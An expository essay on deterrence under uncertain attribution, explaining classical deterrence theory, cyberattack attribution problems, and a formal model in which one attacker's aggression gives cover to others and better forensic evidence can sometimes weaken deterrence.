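# Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

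## Deterrence and the problem of an unknown culprit

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), by the political scientist Joseph Nye, defines deterrence roughly as keeping someone from an action by convincing them that they would lose more than they would gain. This definition fits a state that fears invasion as well as a court that wants fewer burglaries. In the best-known form, deterrence by punishment, a defender threatens to punish a violation, which may be an attack on the defender or a breach of an agreed limit. This requires knowing who committed the violation, unlike deterrence by denial, which makes the violation unlikely to succeed. When several actors could have committed the violation and the defender cannot tell which of them did, the threat is less likely to deter any of them, and a defender who carries it out anyway may punish the wrong one.

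### The classical theory and its known adversary

Most deterrence theory developed around nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling defined deterrence as preventing action "by fear of consequences", and the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that it depends on everything the other party expects to gain and lose. *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a report from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, quotes both and lists four requirements for a threat to work. The defender must communicate the threat to the adversary. The adversary must believe that the defender can carry it out, believe that the defender would, and decide how to act by weighing costs against benefits.

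Theorists focused mostly on the defender's willingness to fight, or credibility. *Deterrence theory* (2010), a review of the field, presents the puzzle as a two-player game. A Challenger either keeps the status quo or attacks. If it attacks, a Defender either concedes or fights. Classical theory assumes that both players regard a fight, which may mean nuclear war, as the worst possible outcome. The Defender would therefore concede if attacked, and the Challenger, expecting this, attacks.

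Classical theorists offered two solutions. The Defender could bind itself beforehand so that it can no longer back down. Or it could make what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, by taking steps that raise the risk of an accidental war. A sane government might take such steps even though it would not start the war on purpose. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect a "vindictive and irrational" response. Zagare (2023) objects that the theory then treats the same players as rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. In the alternative Zagare developed with Marc Kilgour, a threat is credible if the Defender would rather fight than concede, as some defenders would.

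The whole dispute concerns a single Challenger whose identity the Defender already knows. That was a fair simplification for nuclear war. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, as Nye points out, and specialists know the isotopic fingerprints of their materials fairly well. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, call the attribution of a massive nuclear strike "easy and reliable". Unlike a missile, a computer virus usually has no "return address", a phrase US Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn used in 2010.

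Cyberattacks made the problem of an unknown culprit urgent, but it existed long before them. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, recall the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Austria had the assassin, Gavrilo Princip, in custody but still had to judge whether he was an agent of the Serbian state.

### Three ways to be wrong

Attribution is the judgement about who committed a violation. Since defenders seldom get proof, it is best stated as a probability. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) builds a formal model around this idea. It sets aside the old problem of whether threats are credible by assuming that the defender would willingly punish the guilty party if it knew who that was. But the defender has only a signal, which is all the evidence available to it about whether a violation occurred and where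 it came from. The signal might be "business as usual", or, for a cyberattack, it might include the systems hit, the location of the servers, and the language and style of the malicious code.

A false alarm occurs when the defender perceives a violation that never happened. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the Democratic National Committee warned the FBI of an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database. The attempt was a simulation by hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired.

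Conversely, a detection failure occurs when the defender does not notice a violation. For more than a year the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction, while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage from within.

A misidentification occurs when a real violation is blamed on the wrong actor. When intruders got into US military networks in 1998, investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

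### The basic condition

Uncertainty about the culprit reduces the deterrent effect of a penalty. If the defender finds the culprit half the time, a penalty of 100 deters about as well as a certain penalty of 50. This calculation leaves out what happens to an actor that does nothing wrong.

An actor that violates collects its gain and runs some risk of the penalty. An actor that refrains collects nothing and, because defenders make mistakes, still runs some risk of the penalty. It therefore refrains when

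gain < penalty × (chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent).

If the penalty is 100, in the same units as the gain, a defender who punishes a guilty actor 90% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time deters every violation worth less than 80. If those chances change to 50% and 30%, the same penalty deters only violations worth less than 20. Of the 60 points lost, 40 come from punishing the guilty less often and 20 from punishing the innocent more often. Each percentage point of either error weakens deterrence by the same amount, so a defender who still punished the guilty 90% of the time, but punished the innocent 70% of the time, would also deter only violations worth less than 20.

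A harsher penalty can, in theory, restore the lost deterrence. At 50% and 30%, raising the penalty to 400 again deters gains of up to 80. But the innocent actor now faces an expected penalty of 120, up from 10 under the first defender. Economists of criminal law have long studied this kind of wrongful punishment, though they usually assume a judge who can commit to a policy in advance.

Baliga and colleagues derive the same condition with the penalty set to 1, and they calculate the difference signal by signal. For each signal, they subtract its probability when nobody attacks from its probability when the actor attacks, then multiply the result by the probability that the defender punishes this actor after seeing it. The sum over all signals is the largest gain that the threat can deter. A signal that is equally likely with and without an attack adds nothing to the sum, however harshly the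 defender responds to it.

The errors affect different parts of the condition. Detection failures lower the chance of punishment if guilty, and false alarms that end in punishment raise the chance of punishment if innocent. Misidentification lowers the first chance, since the culprit tends to escape when the defender blames somebody else. It also creates a risk of being punished for someone else's attack, but an actor weighs the difference between the two chances, which doesn't change if the risk is the same whether or not it attacks. This is the case in the model of Baliga and colleagues, where at most one actor has an opportunity to attack at a time.

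If a penalty can be imposed only once, imposing it on the wrong government weakens deterrence, because a government already under full sanctions for something it did not do has little left to lose by doing it.

### From evidence to suspicion

To get from a signal to a culprit, the defender in such models uses Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The result for each suspect is its suspicion, the probability of guilt that the defender assigns to it after seeing the signal. For a suspect B, and a violation that certainly happened,

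suspicion of B = (prior probability of B × chance of this signal if B did it) ÷ (the same product, added up over all suspects).

Suppose a defender has two suspects, A and B, and believes from their past conduct that A commits three out of four violations of this type. Investigators then find comments in the code written in B's language. B leaves such traces in 60% of its operations, and A in 20%, because A sometimes reuses B's tools. Out of 100 violations, A would commit 75 and leave the trace in 15 of them, while B would commit 25 and also leave it in 15. So even though B is three times as likely as A to leave the trace in any given operation, the two are equally likely to be the culprit.

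If the defender had initially thought A and B equally likely to be the culprit, the same trace would have raised the probability that it was B to 75%. A defender that punishes only above 60% would then punish B, whereas before it would have held back, even though the forensic evidence is the same.

The same calculation can include false alarms. Suppose that for every 100 real violations, harmless activity leaves the same trace 20 times. Of the 50 resulting traces, 15 come from A, 15 from B and 20 from harmless activity, so suspicion of each actor falls from 50% to 30%.

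This is why Baliga and colleagues call attribution both technical and strategic. It depends on forensics and on beliefs about how each suspect behaves, so a change in one suspect's behaviour affects how suspicious all the others look.

### How defenders arrive at a probability

The percentages above were assumed. A real defender has to estimate them, and the quality of its estimates depends heavily on how much effort it makes. Rid and Buchanan argue against the common view that a case is either solvable or unsolvable. They divide an investigation into three levels: the technical question of how the intrusion worked, the operational question of what the whole attack looked like and what sort of attacker carried it out, and the strategic question of who is responsible and why. Log files and code can often settle the technical question. The answers at each higher level rely more on judgement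 and less on evidence, and a lot of technical detail does not by itself make the strategic conclusion more certain.

They argue that the quality of an attribution depends on the skills, resources and time available, and on the adversary's sophistication. How much a government spends on the search depends in turn on the damage and the political stakes, and the government also decides when the answer is good enough to act on. This is why they say attribution is "what states make of it".

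This is less comforting for attackers than it may sound. An intruder has to avoid every mistake, while the investigators need to find only one. Nye adds that attackers can deny involvement but never know how credible their deception was, because they cannot be sure how good the other side's forensics and intelligence are. Since deterrence works on the would-be violator's own estimate of the odds, a defender with a reputation for finding people out may deter more than its actual record would justify. (A violator who thinks too little of the defender is harder to deter, of course, for the same reason.)

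What a defender does with an attribution also depends on politics. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the US government at first tried not to reveal fully how it had traced the intrusion to North Korea, and many technical experts doubted the claim. A press leak suggesting that the United States had access to North Korean networks reduced the doubts but exposed a sensitive source. Some victims prefer to say nothing. After Israel destroyed an unfinished nuclear site in Syria, Syria at first kept quiet about the attack. Edwards and colleagues argue that such victims stay silent because they have no good response, and naming the perpetrator without acting would make them look weak.

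If more effort goes into attribution when more is at stake, attribution should be better in those cases. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution becomes easier as the attack grows. Uribe and colleagues add that fewer actors are capable of the most severe attacks, so there are fewer suspects. On this view, punishment can deter the attacks that matter most, but the defender needs other means to deal with the many small ones. Edwards and colleagues cite an economic analysis that reaches much the same conclusion, that deterrence is effective for high-value targets and defence is the wiser investment for the rest.

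The argument is plausible, but actors able to mount a very damaging operation are also likely to be good at covering their tracks. Rid and Buchanan themselves expect attribution to take longer against a sophisticated adversary. Stuxnet was about as ambitious as computer sabotage had ever been, and its victims did not know they were under attack. Uribe and colleagues concede that nobody knows exactly how the number of capable attackers varies with the severity of an attack, and that the relation keeps changing.

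### Who did it, and what did they intend?

Even a defender who correctly identifies a culprit may be unsure whom to punish and how hard. Uribe and colleagues note that "who" in a cyberattack can refer to a machine, its owner, its operator or its location. None of these need be the party that gave the order. An attack launched from a military base may be the work of a rogue unit. In 2007 a flood of traffic disrupted Estonia's internet. Estonia suspected Russia, which denied responsibility, and the authorities eventually fined an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity.

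The attacker's intent can also be unclear because, as Rid and Buchanan observe, an attack can do less damage than intended, or more. Executives at the oil company Saudi Aramco suspected that the attackers who disabled 30,000 of its workstations in 2012 had also tried and failed to sabotage oil production. Other intruders break things by accident while exploring a network they do not understand. A minor power cut could be a deliberate warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident.

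In *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, Sakellariadis argues that uncertainty about an attacker's intent makes cyberattacks harder to deter, on top of the difficulty of proving who launched them. Retaliation has to be timely, clear and proportionate, and a defender cannot judge proportion without knowing what the attacker was trying to do. The paper draws on Russia's interference in the 2016 US election and on WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017. In all three cases, the operation's indirect effects obscured the attacker's motives and degree of blame. Fairness aside, intent matters because deterrence requires punishment to be more likely for actors that choose to attack than for those that don't. An actor cannot refrain from harm it never chose to cause, so a defender that punishes accidents as readily as deliberate attacks raises the risk for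 actors that decided not to attack. That reduces the difference in risk that makes its threat effective.

Blagden (2020) argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that the attribution problem is exaggerated. An attacker that uses a cyberattack to coerce must reveal something it wants. The defender can then threaten the interests that the demand exposes, even if it never learns the attacker's identity. This seems right for some cases of coercion, but it does not apply to spies or saboteurs, who need not demand anything. And if several states share the exposed interest, a defender that strikes at it also punishes innocent states.

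## How one violator's aggression lowers the risk for all the others

Because suspicion depends partly on how often each suspect usually attacks, a suspect that starts attacking more often draws suspicion away from the others. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so some of them will attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues built their model around this effect, which they say earlier work on deterrence had overlooked.

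### The players and what they want

One defender faces n attackers. With probability γ (gamma), one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and each is equally likely to get it. That attacker then attacks or refrains. The defender sees a signal and decides which attackers to punish, if any.

The model sets an attacker's harm from punishment at 1 and measures its gain from attacking, x, in the same units. A state can have a high x because it has a lot to win, as China did when its hackers took plans for the F-35 fighter from an American contractor, or because punishment would hardly hurt it. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive online than the United States because it has no vulnerable technology sector to lose. Each attacker knows its own x, but everybody else knows only how likely each value is. An attacker becomes "more aggressive" when higher values of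 x become more likely.

The defender loses an amount K whenever somebody attacks it. If it punishes a guilty attacker, it gains a benefit y, which might come from disrupting the attack, from a reputation that discourages later ones, or from revenge. If it punishes an innocent party, it gets y − 1. Since y lies between 0 and 1, the defender wants to punish the guilty and never wants to punish somebody it knows to be innocent. K is at least as large as y, so the defender would rather not be attacked. Only the defender knows its y, which may differ from one attacker to the next.

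After the "business as usual" signal, the defender punishes nobody. Every other signal is at least as likely after an attack by any of the attackers as it is when nobody attacks. If attribution were perfect, each attacker would produce its own signal, and the defender would punish an attacker if and only if it had attacked. The game would then split into n separate contests between the defender and one attacker, as in classical deterrence theory.

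### From two cutoffs to contagion

Both sides follow cutoff rules. For a given signal, let πᵢ be the chance that it appears when attacker i attacks, π₀ the chance that it appears when nobody attacks, and rᵢ the chance that the defender punishes i after seeing it. Attacker i attacks when its gain exceeds

cutoff of i = Σ (πᵢ − π₀) × rᵢ, added up over all signals.

This applies the basic condition for deterrence to each signal separately. The cutoff determines pᵢ, the probability that i attacks when it has the opportunity. A higher cutoff makes i less likely to attack, because fewer of its possible gains exceed the cutoff.

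The defender knows these probabilities in equilibrium and applies Bayes' rule. After a given signal,

suspicion of i = γ pᵢ πᵢ ÷ [n π₀ + γ Σ pⱼ (πⱼ − π₀)],

where the sum runs over all attackers j, including i. This is the same calculation of suspicion as before, with false alarms in the bottom line. A rise in i's own attack rate increases the suspicion of i. The other attackers' rates appear only in the bottom line, so a rise in any of them reduces it.

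Punishing i brings the defender y in any case and costs it 1 if i turns out to be innocent. It therefore punishes when

y > 1 − suspicion of i,

that is, when the benefit exceeds the probability of innocence. A defender with a y of 0.4 needs to be more than 60% sure. (If y is always below one half, the defender never punishes two attackers for the same violation, because it cannot be more than half sure of both.)

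Suppose attacker A becomes more aggressive and attacks more often. After any sign of an attack, the defender suspects A more and attacker B less. Since B is now more likely to be innocent, the defender needs a larger y before it will punish B, so it punishes B less often. That lowers B's cutoff, and B begins to attack for gains it used to pass up. B's attacks take some of the suspicion off A, and A may then attack a little more. The adjustments continue until the attack rates and the defender's suspicions are consistent with each other again. Baliga and colleagues prove that when any one attacker becomes more aggressive, no attacker ends up attacking less, and in general they all attack more.

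Economists call such actions strategic complements, meaning that when one actor does more, the others gain from doing more too. Unusually, the attackers here affect one another only through what the defender believes. B doesn't profit directly from A's attacks, and the two need never communicate.

When A attacks more, B's own attack would add less to B's risk of punishment. B's overall risk could still go up, because there are more attacks that the defender might wrongly blame on B. But B can do nothing about A's attacks, so it considers only the added risk from its own attack when deciding whether to attack.

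### A worked example

Suppose two suspects, A and B, get opportunities to commit a violation equally often and each use 20% of them. The defender notices every violation and has no false alarms. Each time, it finds a clue that points to the true culprit 70% of the time and to the other suspect 30% of the time.

Out of 100 opportunities, A and B commit 10 violations each. Ten clues point to B, but A caused three of them, so when a clue points to B, there is a 70% chance that B is guilty. A defender that needs 60% certainty punishes B.

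Now A's rate rises to 60%. A commits 30 violations, and nine of them leave a clue pointing to B. B's own violations leave seven such clues, so when a clue points to B, the chance that B is guilty is only seven in 16, or about 44%. The defender stops punishing B, even though B has not changed its behaviour and the forensic evidence is as good as before. A's rate only had to pass 31% for B to escape punishment.

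B can now violate without any risk, so it will violate more, but this also makes it more suspect. If B took every opportunity, a clue pointing to B would mean an 80% chance that B was the culprit, and the defender would punish it again. B's violation rate therefore settles at about 39%, where the clue means exactly a 60% chance that B is the culprit. The defender is then indifferent between punishing B and not, and it punishes B often enough to hold the rate there.

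At the start, the two suspects together commit 20 violations per 100 opportunities. The total would rise to 40 if only A changed, and it rises to about 49 once B adjusts. So nearly a third of the increase comes from B, whose aims and abilities have not changed.

The effect should be strongest among attackers that leave similar traces, because the defender confuses them more easily. If clues pointed to the true culprit 90% of the time, the same rise in A's rate would lower suspicion of B from 90% to 75%. The effect also weakens if there are many suspects and the misleading clues fall evenly on all of them. With ten suspects, nine of them still at 20%, A's rise would lower suspicion of B only from 70% to 66%. A defender with a fixed threshold of 60% would still punish B in either case. In the full model, y varies from one occasion to the next, so even a small drop in suspicion can make punishment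 somewhat less likely.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

Feedback of this kind often allows several stable outcomes. In *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*, Tabarrok (1997) assumed that the chance of punishment falls as total crime rises, because police, courts and prisons become overloaded. Each crime therefore makes crime a little safer for everybody else. In one version of the model, a person who becomes more inclined to crime ends up adding nearly twice as much crime as they would if nobody else reacted. The same conditions can support either a low-crime or a high-crime outcome, and a seemingly minor event can move a city from one to the other.

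*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) shows this effect in a compact model. Two people each decide whether to commit a crime, and the authority can investigate only one of them. It picks the one who looks more guilty. Suppose the crime is worth 70 to each person, the penalty is 100, and the authority would catch a lone offender 90% of the time. A lone offender then faces an expected penalty of 90, which is more than the crime is worth, so neither person wants to offend if the other doesn't. But if both offend, each has a 50% chance of escaping, so the expected penalty falls to 50 and neither wants to stop.

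Suspicion is also scarce in a sense, since more of it for A leaves less for B. But Baliga and colleagues point out that suspicion depends on the suspects' relative attack rates, whereas the strain on the police depends on total crime. Attackers therefore cannot make themselves safe by all attacking more at once. If A and B in the example both double their rates from 20% to 40%, a clue pointing to B still implies a 70% chance that B is guilty. With false alarms, a general rise even makes each of them look guiltier. Suppose that harmless activity produces a clue pointing to B in 5% of the cases where nobody attacks. A clue pointing to B then implies a 50% chance that B is guilty at attack rates of 20%, but a 61% chance at 40%, because a smaller share of the clues are false alarms.

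The proof that there is only one equilibrium uses the same idea. Suppose there were two, with higher attack rates in the second. The attacker whose rate increases by the largest proportion becomes more active relative to the others, so after every signal it is at least as suspect as in the first. The defender therefore punishes it at least as often, and its cutoff for attacking is at least as high, so it cannot be attacking more often. This contradicts the assumption.

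The difference matters for policy. Tabarrok defends the governor of Indiana, who sent state troopers into the city of Gary to fight crime although everybody knew they could not stay. If Gary had a second, calmer equilibrium, a temporary push might move it there for good. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, attack rates return to their earlier levels after a crackdown unless the attackers' gains, the evidence or the defender's willingness to punish has changed. But a passing scare cannot trigger a lasting wave of attacks either.

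This reassurance holds only if the quality of the evidence does not depend on the number of attacks. Good attribution takes skilled investigators and time, as Rid and Buchanan argued, and both are limited. If many attacks left less effort for each investigation, the crime-wave mechanism would operate alongside suspicion, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Aggressive and mild attackers

In the example, A ends up violating at 60% and B at 39%. The threat still deters A from any violation worth less than 0.7, since the defender punishes A after 70% of its violations. B's cutoff was also 0.7 at first but has dropped. If 20% of B's possible gains lie above 0.7 and the rest are spread evenly below it, the new cutoff is about 0.54. If both had kept a cutoff of 0.7, A would have violated at 60% and B at 20%.

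Baliga and colleagues prove this narrowing in general for attackers that are equally easy to detect and identify. The more aggressive one attacks more often, but it is also more suspect and faces more punishment, so it holds out for larger gains. The milder one attracts less suspicion and attacks for smaller gains. Their attack rates therefore differ by less than they would if both faced the same threat. An observer who judged hostility from attack rates alone would underestimate how different the two are. (If the aggressive attacker is also much harder to trace, the result can fail.)

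This makes it risky to ignore the mild attackers. If the defender assumed that A was behind every attack, B could attack without punishment and would not stay mild for long. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga describes an America so suspicious of Russia that China or "even France" could hack it and expect Russia to get the blame.

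The United States has tended to treat its adversaries one at a time. The 2018 National Defense Strategy proposed focusing on states that pose strategic threats, particularly China and Russia. Ben Buchanan's 2014 "mosaic" account of cyber deterrence matches different responses to different kinds of attack but still considers adversaries one by one. Baliga and colleagues argue that a defender that watches only China and Russia encourages everybody else to attack, and that these extra attacks then make China and Russia less suspect. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky adds that, similarly, when many firms pollute a river, punishing only one can embolden the rest.

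In the model, a defender that becomes more willing to punish A, and no less willing to punish B, reduces attacks by both. When A attacks less, the defender is more likely to suspect B of any attack that occurs, so B attacks less too. Concentrating on the main rivals backfires when it makes the defender less willing to punish the others, because it has stopped looking at them or has decided in advance who is guilty. A government with limited investigators and attention may well do this, but that is an additional assumption about how governments work, and the contagion result does not establish it.

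Contagion also works in reverse. If A attacks less often, because of a treaty or because it has acquired something to lose, a clue pointing to B is stronger evidence against B, and B has to be more careful. So a settlement with the most active rival also improves deterrence against rivals that did not sign it.

### How much rests on the assumptions

In equilibrium the attackers know how good the defender's evidence is and how often the other attackers strike, but real attackers know neither precisely. Baliga and colleagues argue that their results on evidence would hold even if attackers had only a rough idea of it, which seems reasonable. But the contagion also requires that the defender notice A's new aggression and that B realise this. If A attacks more but nobody detects it, the defender suspects B as much as before. B's cover comes from A's reputation, which may lag well behind A's actual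 behaviour, whether A has become more aggressive or less.

In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) study a single attacker and a defender that can send signals about its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria, the defender does better by making those signals noisy. There can be no contagion with only one attacker, so the model doesn't show how noisy signals would affect a group of suspects.

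Attackers in the model also neither harm nor help one another. This is doubtful for allies that share tools, and for rivals that would enjoy seeing each other punished. Such a rival may attack partly in the hope that somebody else is punished for it, a motive the model leaves out. Other links between attackers could weaken the contagion. If A's attacks lead the defender to repair its networks, B finds less to steal, so B's gain from attacking falls along with its risk.

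The attackers in the model never act as defenders, although most states with serious cyber forces are both. Baliga and colleagues sketch what might happen if attackers could also defend, but leave that version of the model to future research. A state might blame the wrong country for an attack and retaliate, and that country might strike back, so that one mistake would spread through the whole system. But if the wrongly punished country could not work out who had hit it, the chain might end there.

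The contagion result also assumes that the defender decides case by case, and it does not always hold if the defender can commit to a policy in advance. The assumption that opportunities to attack arise one at a time matters less, because the model still applies to simultaneous attacks if each leaves independent evidence and their costs and benefits are additive.

The model's most questionable assumption may be that the defender uses Bayes' rule. The contagion depends on the defender properly weighing how often each suspect attacks in general. A defender that looked only at the clue would put the probability of B's guilt at 70% however active A had become, so B would gain no cover. In vignette experiments, where participants judge a short invented scenario, Gomez (2019), in *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations*, found that mental shortcuts and motivated reasoning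 are crucial to how people judge cyber operations. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty right after an attack leads the public to blame "familiar enemies". A defender that did the same would give B more cover than the model predicts, even after the familiar enemy had become less active.

### Evidence for the contagion

No one seems to have tested the contagion directly, either in the laboratory or in data on real attacks. Baliga and colleagues support it with incidents, such as the Russian attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In these incidents attackers exploited somebody else's bad reputation, but that doesn't show that Russia attacked more often than it would have if North Korea had been quiet.

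The crime-wave models have more data behind them. Fu and Wolpin (2018), in *Structural Estimation of a Becker-Ehrlich Equilibrium Model of Crime*, fitted a model with several equilibria to property crime in 238 American metropolitan areas. They estimate that Atlanta's crime rate would fall by 15% if the city were in the same type of equilibrium as Philadelphia, but that the type of equilibrium explains almost none of the difference between Houston and Philadelphia. However, their model assumes that the chance of arrest depends on the number of crimes, and it provides no evidence about suspicion moving from one offender to another.

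Survey experiments have examined one part of the mechanism, the defender's cutoff. For *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. Intelligence services might be 70% certain that China was behind a cyberattack in one scenario and 40% certain that it was Britain in the other. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), support for retaliation required about 60% certainty, but the threshold depended on the suspect. At 50% certainty, respondents were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain.

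This fits a model in which y differs between attackers. It also suggests that a friendly state is doubly protected, because the defender suspects it less to begin with and demands more certainty before punishing it. But the respondents were ordinary citizens, and the researchers gave them the probabilities, so the experiment could not show whether more aggression by China would have made people less inclined to suspect Britain.

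A fairly simple laboratory test would need two possible violators, a defender who sees an unreliable clue to the culprit, and a publicly announced increase in what one violator stands to gain. The model predicts that the other violator will offend more often too, and that this effect will disappear if the clue becomes perfectly reliable. Data on real cyberattacks are harder to use. New hacking tools and political crises can make many states more active at once, which would look like one state's aggression encouraging the others. The records also list whoever was blamed, so if B attacks more because A is likely to be blamed, some of B's extra attacks will be recorded as A's.

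## When better forensic evidence strengthens or weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues prove that some improvements in forensic evidence always strengthen deterrence, but that others can lead to more attacks. The US Department of Defense seemed to assume that every improvement helps in its 2015 cyber strategy, which called attribution "a fundamental part" of deterring cyberattacks. That assumption is plausible because no attacker could hide behind another if attribution were perfect.

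### A test for new evidence

Suppose a defender acquires better forensic tools and adjusts its suspicions and punishments accordingly, while all suspects keep attacking at their old rates. If attacking now adds at least as much to each suspect's risk of punishment as it did before, no suspect will attack more often once everyone has adjusted. Contagion then works in the defender's favour, so later adjustments can only reinforce this result.

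The evidence has to pass this test for every suspect, because if even one becomes harder to identify, it can attack more and lead the others to do the same. Evidence that fails the test may still reduce attacks, but this isn't guaranteed.

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as long as the filter that removes them doesn't also remove signs of real attacks. If the Democratic National Committee stopped mistaking its own security tests for Russian attacks, an alarm from its servers would be stronger evidence of a real attack, and the United States would be more willing to respond. Potential attackers would also have more reason to refrain, because they would be less likely to be punished for attacks that never happened.

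Detecting more violations always helps if the defender traces the new ones to the right culprit. Suppose Stuxnet had contained a technical feature found only in American attacks. If Iran had become better at detecting such attacks, the United States would have faced a greater risk of punishment, and Iran would have been no more likely to punish somebody else. Iran's other adversaries would then have attacked less as well, because of contagion.

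Better detection also helps if it doesn't affect identification, meaning that the defender notices all suspects' attacks at the same rate and the traces point to each suspect as reliably as before. In that case, suspicion depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate, so doubling the detection rate raises suspicion exactly as much as halving the false alarm rate.

Strangely, a defender can gain by missing an attack that it would otherwise blame on the wrong actor. In the earlier example, once suspect A's violation rate had risen to 60%, nine of A's violations and seven of B's left a clue pointing to B, and the defender was too unsure to punish either. If the defender had missed those nine violations by A, A would be no safer, since it escaped punishment for them anyway. But every clue pointing to B would then come from a violation by B, so the defender would punish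 B.

Baliga and colleagues apply this to the 1998 intrusions, which investigators first blamed on Iraq but which teenagers had carried out. If that mistake made the United States reluctant to respond to real Iraqi attacks, it would have been better off not noticing the teenagers. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that detection is useful only for guiding punishment, whereas in practice a defender that notices an intrusion can also repair the weakness that allowed it. The defender could also get the same benefit while still detecting such intrusions, as long as it recognised that it couldn't attribute them and didn't treat them as evidence against B.

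### When better detection muddies identification

To show how better detection can weaken deterrence, Baliga and colleagues invent a case in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. The two have the same number of opportunities to attack. An attacker loses 1 if punished. Israel would gain 1 from four-fifths of its opportunities and 1/2 from the rest, while Saudi Arabia would gain 1 from half of its opportunities and 1/4 from the rest. There are no false alarms, and Iran punishes a suspect only if it is more than 75% sure that the suspect attacked.

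At first, two-thirds of Israeli attacks leave a trace that looks Israeli, and Iran misses the others. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli, or leave an unmistakably Saudi trace. Iran punishes whichever country the trace points to. Israel therefore faces a two-thirds chance of punishment if it attacks, which deters it when it would gain only 1/2. Saudi Arabia faces a one-third chance, which deters it when it would gain only 1/4. So Israel attacks in 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 1/2.

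Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack. But the attacks it used to miss look Saudi. The table shows how many times Israel and Saudi Arabia attack when each has 30 opportunities.

| What Iran sees | Before (Israeli / Saudi) | Better detection, old attack rates | Better detection, after everyone adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 10 |
| Trace that looks Israeli | 16 / 5 | 16 / 5 | 20 / 10 |
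| Trace that looks Saudi | 0 / 5 | 8 / 5 | 10 / 10 |
| All attacks | 24 / 15 | 24 / 15 | 30 / 30 |

A trace that looks Saudi used to prove Saudi guilt. At the old attack rates, it now implies only a 38% chance that Saudi Arabia is guilty, so Iran stops punishing after it. Saudi Arabia can now attack without being punished, and it does so at every opportunity. Saudi attacks that look Israeli double from 5 to 10, and the chance that an Israeli-looking trace comes from Israel falls from 76% to 62%. Iran therefore stops punishing Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity. Iran now notices 50 attacks, up from 26, and punishes none of them.

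The change fails the test because, at the old attack rates, the risk Saudi Arabia runs by attacking falls from one-third to zero. The risk disappears partly because the example is simple. Iran always needs the same certainty, each attacker has only two possible gains, and the Israeli-looking trace was barely strong enough to begin with. If these varied more, the same change would probably weaken deterrence gradually.

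### What "more informative" means

Iran's new evidence makes it easier to tell that an attack took place but harder to tell who was behind it. The example therefore doesn't show whether evidence can backfire when it improves in every respect. Answering that question requires a definition of evidence that is better in every respect, which the statistician David Blackwell provided in 1951.

By Blackwell's definition, new evidence is more informative than old evidence if someone who saw only the new signals, and did not know the truth, could reproduce the old ones by relabelling them, at random if necessary. For every possible truth (A attacked, B attacked, nobody attacked), the following must hold:

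chance of old signal t = Σ (chance of new signal s × chance of relabelling s as t), added up over all new signals s.

The chances of relabelling must be the same whatever the truth is. Relabelling is like blurring a photograph, which cannot be undone from the blurred copy alone. A decision-maker that faces fixed odds never does worse with more informative evidence, because it can ignore the additional detail. Iran's old and new evidence cannot be ranked this way, because no relabelling turns either into the other.

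### How a missing clue can clear a guilty suspect

More informative evidence can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. In a second invented case from Baliga and colleagues, the United States faces possible attacks from North Korea. An attack is worth 1/3 to North Korea, punishment lowers its payoff by 1, and the United States punishes if it is more than 50% sure that North Korea attacked. The only clue is traffic from North Korean servers, which appears after 75% of attacks but also in 25% of cases without an attack.

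North Korea attacks in 1/4 of its opportunities. Out of 48 opportunities, its 12 attacks produce nine clues, and the 36 cases without an attack produce another nine, which are false alarms. A clue therefore means exactly a 50% chance that North Korea is guilty, which leaves the United States indifferent between punishing and not punishing. It punishes after 2/3 of the clues. If North Korea attacked less often, most clues would be false alarms and the United States would stop punishing, which would make attacking worthwhile. If it attacked more often, the United States would punish after every clue, so North Korea would do better not to attack.

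Investigators then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. It turns up in a quarter of all attacks, always together with the suspicious traffic. If they find it, they can be certain that North Korea is responsible. Traffic without the snippet is now weaker evidence of guilt, because a North Korean attack might well have contained it. At the old attack rate, six attacks and nine false alarms would produce traffic without the snippet, so the chance of guilt would be only 40%.

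In general, if an innocent explanation never produces the clue,

odds of guilt without the clue = previous odds × chance that the clue would be missing if the suspect were guilty.

Two-thirds of the attacks that produce suspicious traffic lack the snippet, so its absence lowers the probability that the suspect is guilty from 50% to 40% (odds of 2 to 3). The more likely a guilty suspect is to leave a clue, the more its absence counts in the suspect's favour.

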